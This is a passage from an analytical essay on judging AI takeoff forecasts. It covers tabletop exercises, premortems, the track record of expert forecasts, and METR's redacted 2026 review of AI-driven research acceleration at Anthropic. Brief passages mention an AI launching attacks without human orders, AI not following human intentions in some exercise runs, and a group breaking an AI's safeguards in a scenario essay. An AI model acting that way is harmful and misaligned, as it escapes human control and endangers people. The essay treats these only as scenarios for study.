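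Intelligence Rising is a game of this kind about competition to build advanced AI. Players run governments and companies, and choose technologies to develop from a branching diagram that shows what each advance makes possible. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They reported that races between players often made the situation unstable. International agreements emerged but were hard to keep, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These findings are mainly facilitators' observations, so memorable games may have influenced them too much.

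The AI Futures Project has run its own tabletop exercise more than 30 times. Each session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the team's scenario, when an American company has just built AI that codes better than any person, China has stolen a copy, and research is speeding up on both sides. The team starts there because it regards this as the last point in the scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction.

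Most runs of the tabletop exercise end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every run, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a few escalate into a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. In some runs, governments fail to react and leave the leading company in charge.

RAND, an American research organisation, has used a different format since the 1990s, first for nuclear and cyber crises and more recently for advanced AI. Players act as senior officials in a future crisis, such as a wave of attacks that an AI may have launched without human orders. They must decide how to respond before they know whether a foreign state, a criminal group or the AI itself is responsible. Then they return to the present and discuss what they should have prepared. This last stage is somewhat like a premortem, but the players have played through a crisis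 instead of assuming that a particular plan has failed.

How often an outcome occurs in such exercises is not its probability. The AI Futures Project's players start with AI that is already accelerating research, so most runs unsurprisingly reach superintelligence. They also start with a successful theft, which gives them an obvious reason to launch cyberattacks of their own. Earlier runs helped shape *AI 2027*, and the exercise now starts from a point in that scenario. Running it another 30 times from the same opening would not test whether that opening is realistic.

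The umpire's rulings matter just as much. Suppose the player who runs the leading company puts nearly all its chips into automated research. No player knows what would happen, so the umpire must decide whether the next model arrives in two months or in eight. If it arrives in two, the players may not have time to finish a treaty, and they will conclude that diplomacy is too slow. The same players might have reached an agreement in eight months and concluded the opposite, because the umpire held a different view of returns to research.

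These exercises provide better evidence about people than about technology. An official who insists that her government would step in early may find, when she plays the president, that she keeps waiting for proof. An organiser can also learn something about takeoff by recording each ruling and asking the umpire to defend it, since every ruling is a small forecast with a reason behind it. Better still, the organiser could recruit two similar groups and give one an umpire who expects returns to hold up and the other an umpire who expects them to diminish. If the players' agreements collapse just as often in both groups, the speed of AI research is probably not the cause.

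## Premortems: assuming the failure and explaining it

In a premortem, the leader tells everyone at the start that the plan has failed and they have to explain why, whereas players in a tabletop exercise find out as they go whether their plan works. The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), presents the method as the opposite of a medical postmortem, which comes too late to help the patient. A team that explains the failure before the project begins can still change the plan.

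### Klein's procedure

A typical session has five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially the kind they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They keep going round until the leader has recorded them all.
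5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Writing separately protects people from anchoring on each other's ideas, as in the private rounds of Delphi and IDEA. Taking turns to speak stops a talkative member from dominating the session.

In a premortem at one very large company, an executive said that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Few people would volunteer that in an ordinary planning meeting. In another premortem, for software to help military planners of air campaigns, a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention. Klein picked these cases to recommend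 his method, so they show what a good session can produce but not how often it does.

### Two explanations of why it might work

One explanation is that people think harder about a failure when they are told it did happen, because they then have to come up with a cause. When they are asked "Could this fail?", they can answer "Probably not" and stop there.

The other is that the exercise makes it acceptable to criticise. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop's agenda and then asked for questions or comments about the plan. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. The silence turned out to be part of the lesson. In a premortem, finding faults is the task, so a person who finds a serious one looks competent instead of disloyal. This protection is partial because people read their reasons aloud under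 their own names. A junior employee who thinks the director is the problem may still leave that out.

Which AI experts a premortem should help depends on which of the two explanations is right. If premortems work mainly because people treat the failure as certain, they should help a professor working alone. If they work mainly because they give people permission to dissent, they should help most inside an AI company or a ministry, where people have bosses, and do little for a professor who already says what she likes.

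### More reasons, but not necessarily better ones

Klein cites only one piece of research for the method, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to his article, they found that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that they actually measured how many reasons people gave. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

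Suppose an official can think of ten ways for an AI policy to fail, and four of them are real dangers. If she comes up with 30% more, she has thirteen. The share of real dangers on her list rises from 40% to 54% if the three new ones are all real, but drops to 31% if they are all fanciful, and her staff then waste time investigating them. The 1989 result is compatible with both cases. Other writers have nevertheless repeated the word "correctly", for example in *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), which recommends premortems to people who build machine-learning systems.

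In experiments by Mitchell and her colleagues, whether an outcome was described as certain mattered more than whether it was set in the past or the future, even though their name for the technique, "prospective hindsight", emphasizes looking back. People gave longer explanations for events described as certain and relied more on specific episodes. Interviewers may therefore do about as well by saying "Your plan will fail in 2029. Why?" as by asking an expert to pretend that it is already 2030, but they should avoid saying that the plan "might" fail.

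### What the experiments measured

Most later experiments measured confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The students evaluated it under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group.

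The comparison with the cons-only group is the most informative, because both groups were looking for faults but only one had been told that the plan had failed. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and we can't tell whether the students were, because nobody carried out the lockdown plan. Since confidence rose afterwards, an organiser who asks for a probability straight after people list reasons for failure will probably get a more pessimistic answer than one who waits until they have suggested repairs.

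Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, got a similar result with 53 students and a university email that gave people five days to change their passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had completely failed lost more confidence than students who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no detectable difference. The second result weakly supports the idea that premortems work because people treat the failure as certain. It is weak evidence because an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and the students had no boss present to fear.

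Researchers can test whether people become better calibrated only when they know the outcomes. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) compared lawyers' stated chances of reaching their goals in a case with the results. The lawyers were overconfident, and those who first listed reasons why they might not succeed were no better calibrated than the rest. The exercise differed from a premortem because the lawyers considered a possible failure instead of assuming one, but the result is a reason not to assume that listing reasons will fix overconfidence. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, people who gave reasons for and against their answer became less overconfident, but the researchers who ran it did not find this effect in a second experiment. Reasons against a favoured answer did change confidence more than reasons for it.

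The best evidence about the quality of the reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins also summarises. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The case was based on a real project, so the researchers knew which surprises had occurred. Expert judges, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and were better at finding the rare and damaging surprises that had occurred in the original project.

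That is much closer to "correctly identify" than anything Mitchell and her colleagues measured. But 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams, all working on one case. The engineers also knew a lot about weapons projects, whereas nobody has worked on an intelligence explosion.

Some evidence suggests that premortems can improve how people perform. In 2017, teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six field exercises under time pressure, with a premortem before half of the exercises and the usual military review before the rest. After a premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. Premortems had a less consistent advantage over imagining the worst case, which is a stricter comparison. One experiment with 72 participants found no reliable difference in the number of reasons or solutions, while another with 82 found more reasons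 after the premortem.

Teams can also identify a problem and then not act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members through the early part of a year-long project. The average team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Many of the reasons involved overly complicated games, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their plans. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and concluded that they had greatly improved the identification of risks. This does not by itself show that the projects became safer.

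### Blaming the weather

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) looked for side effects of the method in three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, listing at least two reasons for a bad result. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or had no such task.

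The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to act to improve their results.

Blaming outside causes is sometimes correct, since someone watching at home can't influence a basketball game, but it could ruin a premortem at an AI company. Staff might write that a rival raced ahead, that the government reacted late and that the chips arrived sooner than expected. Even if all of that were true, it wouldn't help them change their own policy. They might leave out that their managers raised the danger threshold when a model was about to cross it. The leader could ask everyone to include at least one cause that the company controls. Gandhi and colleagues studied people working on their own predictions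 and goals, so it is uncertain how strong the effect would be in a team, where members can point out each other's excuses.

### Which plan has failed?

A premortem needs a plan that can fail, but an intelligence explosion is an event. An expert asked to explain why one happened will write a scenario instead. The organiser therefore has to name a plan that the event could defeat, such as a company's promise to pause training at a certain threshold or a government's programme for monitoring AI companies.

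The organiser must also define failure, because people who share a plan may disagree about what counts as one. A company might consider an intelligence explosion a success as long as its AI does what people intend, while a government might call the same event a failure because it lost any say in what followed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions that are hard to reverse to come in rapid succession, so a plan could fail because officials had no time to think, even if the AI did what people intended.

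The engineer who criticised the air-campaign software knew about laptops, but nobody has comparable knowledge of research that runs without people, so reasons such as "the AI found a much better algorithm" are guesses. Participants do know how their own organisations work, including whose signature an emergency order needs, how carefully anyone checks the chip records and which rules managers tend to bend. A premortem is likely to reveal more about these things than about returns to AI research, so there is good reason to invite the people who would carry out the plan as well as AI experts.

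An expert without a plan can test a forecast instead. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a version in which experts make a judgement, then imagine that it proved wrong. Each expert writes down possible reasons before the group shares them. Clara, who expects a takeoff of six months, would explain why it took twenty years, and her colleague would explain the reverse. If Clara writes that experiments had to wait for chips and her colleague writes that AI learned to do without most experiments, they can discuss how much AI progress depends on experiments.

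A premortem on a government plan can also put the plan itself at risk. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommend premortems for national security strategy but warn that news of one could leak and undermine support for the plan, and that participants could use the exercise to water the plan down or delay it. Miller and Rosenblum have therefore run their own quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. Miller, who led an outside team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, recalls that the team learned something new from the premortem in each of a couple of dozen reviews. But without a record, nobody outside the room can learn what reasons for failure the group gave or check later whether they were right. Publishing the list of reasons without names would be a reasonable compromise for most AI policies.

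### Two prompts for one plan

Imagining only disaster may make people too cautious, and Briefly's *Double-Barreled Pre-Mortems*, a summary of an article on the method, notes that premortems tend to promote risk aversion. Klein now teaches a "double-barreled" version, which ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems* describes as balancing risk and inaction. An organiser can apply this to an intelligence explosion by asking people to explain two opposite failures of one plan.

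Suppose the government from the earlier scenario exercise has appointed the inspectors and passed the emergency law, which takes effect if the inspectors report that AI research is running at twice its former pace. Ten people, including officials, inspectors and AI researchers, take part in a premortem of this plan. The leader reads them the first prompt: "It is 2029. AI research ran away and our plan failed."

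One official writes that a company ran its best model in a rented data centre abroad, where the inspectors had no right to go. Another writes that the inspectors sent a warning, but the company's lawyers spent four months disputing what "former pace" meant. An inspector writes that the best inspectors had left for jobs at the companies they inspected, because the government paid them a third as much. Only the last two are mainly faults in the government's own work, so the leader asks for more like those.

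The second prompt is "It is 2032. No explosion came and our plan proved wasteful." A researcher writes that AI took over nearly all the coding, but good ideas became so scarce that new models arrived no faster. An official writes that the inspectors measured the amount of code instead of the pace of progress, so they raised a false alarm and the law stopped harmless medical research for a year. Someone from the finance ministry writes that the programme had no end date, and no minister wanted to be the one who closed it.

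The group can now turn each reason into an early sign, and each sign into a question with a date and a clear answer. (The conditional trees described earlier do the same with events that would change a forecast.)

| Imagined failure | Reason | Early sign | Forecast question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2029, runaway research | The best model ran out of the inspectors' reach | A company buys or rents more chips than it can account for | Will the audit of December 2027 locate at least 95% of each company's chips? |
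| 2029, runaway research | Lawyers disputed the threshold | Inspectors disagree about the same evidence | In a trial in June 2027, will at least eight of ten inspectors give the same verdict on a test file? |
| 2029, runaway research | Good inspectors left for the companies | Resignations rise | Will more than a fifth of inspectors have moved to AI companies by the end of 2027? |
| 2032, wasted effort | Ideas became scarce | AI does more of the research, but new models take as long as before | Will the average time between new internal models be shorter in 2028 than in 2027? |
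| 2032, wasted effort | Nobody could close the programme | Budgets pass without review | Will parliament vote on whether to continue the programme before 2030? |

As with the scenarios, a sign that fits both stories doesn't help tell them apart. AI writing 95% of a company's code would fit both, but someone who had heard only the first prompt might well have proposed it as a sign.

Some repairs deal with both failures. A precise definition of "former pace", which the inspectors have tested on sample files, would shorten the lawyers' dispute and make the false alarm less likely. Other repairs help with one failure but worsen the other. An end date would save money if no explosion came, but it could leave the government without inspectors if one came late. After a single prompt, the officials would probably have noticed only one of these effects.

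The two prompts are useful for experts with strong views. A sceptic such as Naam could easily answer the second prompt, and Kokotajlo the first. Each would learn more from the other prompt, because he would have to give his best explanation of an outcome he thinks unlikely. If he can't think of a plausible reason, the outcome may really be remote, or he may just never have thought about it. His colleagues' lists would help to tell which.

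### Reasons without odds

A premortem produces reasons rather than probabilities. An expert who gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance and one who gives it 60% could write identical lists after the first prompt, because both had to assume that it happened. If eight of the ten participants mention the rented data centre, that doesn't mean it has an 80% chance, since they may all have read the same article.

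Assuming an event can also make it feel more likely, as imagining Carter's victory did for Carroll's students. Hirt and Markman review earlier experiments that consistently showed the same effect when people had to imagine or explain a hypothetical outcome. The effect is related to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once we know it happened. A premortem deliberately uses this false sense of certainty to get people thinking, and the feeling may persist after the session ends.

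Considering another outcome can counteract the effect. Hirt and Markman found that people benefited from considering any alternative outcome, not only the opposite one, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. This supports using two prompts, though they work only if people can picture both outcomes fairly easily. A page of vivid detail about 2029 followed by one dull sentence about 2032 would make the second outcome harder to picture. Giving half the group the 2032 prompt first would also be sensible, in case the most recent story has more influence.

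As with scenarios, the organiser should ask for probabilities before and after the session. Suppose an official gives an intelligence explosion by 2029 a 10% chance beforehand, 18% after the first prompt and 13% after the second. Some of the increase may be justified if she has just learned that companies can rent chips abroad without telling anyone. If she can't name anything new she learned, her original 10% better reflects what she believes.

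### Premortems on AI takeoff

No full premortem on AI takeoff appears to have been published, and I found no sign of a controlled test of the method on that subject. The closest is perhaps *Dateline 1st January 2036* (2024), an essay written as if from 2036 about AI warnings that people had ignored. One of its examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, which wanted to cause widespread chaos in 1995 but lacked the skills. In the essay's scenario, a later group gets the missing knowledge from an AI after breaking its safeguards. Another example is the decline of Boeing's reputation for safety. The essay is a good account of how people might miss warnings, but it doesn't test a particular plan. It is also mostly about misuse of AI, so it is little help in judging whether AI research would accelerate.

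*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exercise with language models. The researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, many times each. They recorded the factual questions on which a model's forecasts of the same event disagreed, and separately had models predict those questions in advance. One of their prompts was a two-sided premortem, in which the model had to assume that the consensus forecast was too high and then that it was too low. The predicted questions matched the recorded ones less often than if the researchers had shuffled the two sets at random.

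Reber and colleagues pooled the answers to several prompts, so their result doesn't show how well the premortem works on its own. On the Metaculus events, the models also had to predict the disagreements without the web searches that the forecasts later used. The missing searches can't explain the basketball results, because there the predictions and forecasts drew on the same scouting reports. People may be better than these models at knowing what their own judgements depend on, but we shouldn't assume so. After a premortem, an organiser could also have the experts make forecasts and defend them to each other, then check whether the points they argue about were among the reasons they had listed.

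## Comparing expert judgement with what happened

The outcomes of some forecasts that experts made about AI in 2022 and 2025 are now known, but none of these forecasts was about an intelligence explosion. Many were about test scores on a given date and, like seed questions about benchmarks, are limited because they cover a period in which people still do the research. More direct evidence came in November 2026, when METR published what its staff had found inside Anthropic.

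### Four forecasts about test results

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, best known for its estimates of human extinction, also had questions that would resolve within a few years. In 2025 the institute compared those forecasts with the results. Three questions were about the best score an AI would reach by June 2025 on a standard test: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

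| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actual MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| The actual MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| The actual QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. All four forecasts were too low because AI improved faster than people expected, so the four results aren't independent and are closer to one question asked four times. An onlooker who began with equal trust in the two groups would then favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would be justified only if the results were independent, and would give about 65 to 1.

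That modest advantage applies only to AI. Across all the resolved questions, which included subjects such as climate technology, neither group was clearly more accurate. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was. The tournament is therefore not proof that either worried people or sceptics forecast better.

In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. It would be reasonable to respond by moving experts' dates for particular AI abilities somewhat earlier. How to treat their views on takeoff depends on why they were wrong. Suppose one expert's forecast was too low because she thought companies would buy fewer chips, and another's because he thought researchers would run out of ideas. Only the second mistake bears much on whether AI research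 can speed itself up, because it was about the returns to research. An organiser can't tell the two mistakes apart from the scores alone, so they need to have recorded the experts' reasons at the time.

### *AI 2027* falls behind and catches up

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario, *AI 2027*, early in 2026, once the predictions for 2025 could be checked. It found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace where progress could be measured, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, a development that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 37 months. Kokotajlo had already become more cautious by November 2025, when he was giving "around 2030" as his rough date.

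Later that year the comparison looked quite different. Mowshowitz wrote that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. We can check this roughly. In the scenario, AI triples the pace of the leading company's algorithmic progress in January 2027, having doubled it shortly before. Cotra calculates that overall progress doubles when algorithms improve two to three times as fast. METR's central estimate for October 2026 therefore puts Anthropic between level with the scenario and about three months ahead of it. At the low end of METR's range, the company would be well behind.

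The two assessments also differ because the team's grades for 2025 were mostly about AI that anyone could test, while METR's estimate includes models that only Anthropic has used. So far, events have tested only the opening of the story, in which people still direct the research, whereas sceptics mainly object to what it predicts for the months after that.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for using Anthropic's models, and METR used most of the tokens for data analysis.

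METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and results that someone can check. It excludes choosing which research direction to pursue, the step that many of Field's interviewees expected to be hardest for AI.

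METR plotted each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against time. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

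That interval covers only the scatter of the points around the lines, not the analyst's choices, such as which models to include and where to start. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

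The newest models also have a large influence on the estimate. Anthropic's technical document for the released model Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that the company finished training three of these between July and October. If progress is accelerating, each new model should raise the estimate, as these did, but two or three unusually good models could also raise it for a while.

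### A rival explanation in the baseline

The ratio of 1.9 depends on the earlier pace as much as on the later one, and METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A finding by Epoch AI gives a specific reason to worry about this. For three of its four measures, two separate straight lines best described past progress, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was about two to three times as steep.

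Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so METR's 19-month baseline includes about 11 months before that release and eight after it. Suppose the models improved by one unit a month before the release and two units a month ever since. The baseline average would be (11 × 1 + 8 × 2) / 19, or about 1.4 units a month. The later pace would be about 1.4 times the baseline average, even though the pace had not changed since February 2025 and AI had done none of the research.

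This simple version can't produce a figure of 1.9, and it leaves out the one-off jump in scores that Epoch also found when reasoning models appeared, which would make the baseline look faster. But it shows that a real change in the data can come from a new kind of model instead of from AI speeding up research. An expert can accept the whole measured acceleration and still reasonably doubt how much of it is evidence of a feedback loop.

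### How much of it was AI

METR's staff judged that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Unlike the 1.9 figure, this estimate compares what happened at Anthropic with what would have happened if nobody there had used AI. No one can observe what would have happened, so METR had to rule out other causes and estimate what was left.

It was confident that training compute could not explain why progress had sped up, because compute had not begun to grow any faster. Compute was still growing, and still contributed to progress at both the old pace and the new one. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is missing from the public version.

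AI's effect depends on both estimates. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the pace rose only 1.3 times and AI caused 60% of the increase, the figure is about 1.2. With a threefold rise and a share of 90%, it is 2.8. The 60% and 90% shares are only illustrative, because METR gave no range for the 80%, though it called the figure substantially uncertain. A forecaster who reads "twice as fast, mostly because of AI" and enters 2 into a model leaves out most of this uncertainty.

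METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of important ones in algorithms, computing power or data. But its understanding of these obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result. This uncertainty matters because forecasts of an explosion depend more on what happens next than on the past year's pace. Staff told METR that AI mainly helped people do research and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. The findings therefore fit both the explosion described in CSET's workshop and the expanding pie, in which people keep finding new work that only they can do.

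### What the redactions hide

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether the conclusions depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

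An outsider can therefore check some parts of the case and not others:

| Claim | Basis | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Benchmark scores | Fit other lines to the published chart, but not test the unreleased models |
| Overall progress is about twice as fast, perhaps 1.3 to 3 times | Scores, internal data and interviews, weighed by METR | Compare it with the 1.9, but not see how the other evidence changed it |
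| About 80% of the acceleration is due to AI | METR's judgement of causes | Propose other causes, but not see why METR rejected them |
| No important obstacle is visible for 12 months | Internal data on algorithms, chips and data | Very little |

The claims most relevant to an intelligence explosion are at the bottom of the table, among those outsiders can check least. Infobae reports METR's view that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. NDTV's article also mentions disagreements within METR's team, but readers can't tell what these were about, or whether the doubters had a better argument that was redacted.

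Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That reason is serious but also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, which may reveal more, but it will come from the same company and probably use much of the same data.

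There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It is funded by donations, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. People who report something they did not expect are less likely to have gone looking for it. In its companion review, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, rather than simply taking the most alarming line.

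The companion review also shows what outsiders would have missed without METR. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

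The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It matters only because Anthropic had promised extra security and monitoring once two years of progress took one year. A company that has to say whether it has crossed a threshold has a reason to describe 1.97 as "not yet". Publishing the estimate with its range would have been more informative, and would have shown readers in August how close the company thought it was.

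### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, staff using the company's best internal model reported in October that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. The Decoder described a March survey of 130 employees in which the median estimate for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was four times.

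METR's best-known experiment shows that experienced programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

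If "20% faster" means 20% less time, they thought tasks that would have taken 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 with it, when they had actually taken 119. They therefore overestimated the benefit by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the factor of 12 reported at Anthropic by 1.5 still leaves 8, so an error of that size wouldn't account for the whole claim. But there is no reason to expect the same error in a different setting. People who hand whole tasks to AI have to guess how long the work would have taken them, and that guess could be wrong by far more.

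The 19% figure is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it estimated in February 2026 that tasks took programmers from the original group 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for newly recruited programmers was 4% less time, and its interval also included zero. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and the tasks that AI helped most were the most likely to be missing.

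Some of the confusion comes from whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased the speed of their work and its value. The median estimate was a factor of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value. The two can differ because someone who can make a chart in a minute may make ten when only two are needed. Respondents thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Their answers were consistent, but METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were so large.

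METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on staff opinion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its Opus 4.6 model could easily automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model did too well on most of the autonomy tests for them to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and concluded that the answers were little evidence about the overall risk. Even if all 16 people in a random sample say no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could say yes (at 95% confidence). The survey may also have missed an employee who had found out how to make the model do a junior researcher's job.

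METR was just as strict with the Slack polls in November, although they suggested acceleration. Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because making an employee more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who finishes her code in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait for the same chips.

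The 12 from the polls is close to the tenfold gain in research labour that Cotra thought necessary to double the overall pace, so the reports and the benchmarks seem to agree. This is not confirmation, because dozens of other pairs of numbers would also have looked like agreement.

Records of work don't rely on memory, but interpreting them requires assumptions. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line is as useful and concise as before, researchers' total output has more than doubled under every economic model he tried. His colleagues disagree about the assumptions, and The Decoder quotes Anthropic as admitting that code Claude wrote in late 2025 was somewhat worse than code written by people. Outside reviewers could help settle the question by comparing the length and quality of a random sample of merged code with those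 of older code, which wouldn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed.

### Lifland's three years

We can check whether METR's report justifies Lifland moving his forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The middle of 2030 is about 44 months after November 2026. If progress is twice as fast as he had assumed and stays that way, the wait falls to 22 months, ending in September 2028. To get there by the end of 2027, in 14 months, progress would have to average about three times the pace he had assumed. His earlier forecast presumably included some speed-up already, so news of a doubling should shorten the wait by less than half.

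The higher speed alone therefore doesn't explain the change. The change makes sense if Lifland also took the report as evidence that the loop is stronger than he had thought, so that better AI will keep raising the pace. That follows from the AI Futures Project's model, in which each milestone makes the next one arrive sooner. But his new date then relies heavily on the 80% and on the lack of obstacles, the two findings that are hardest for outsiders to check. If half the acceleration came from a new training method that won't be repeated, the same model should give a later date.

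Before the report appeared, Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep powerful AI under control, had said what would change its view. Its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts a gain as fourfold only if Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls such a gain very unlikely, but says that believing in it would radically shorten its author's timelines.

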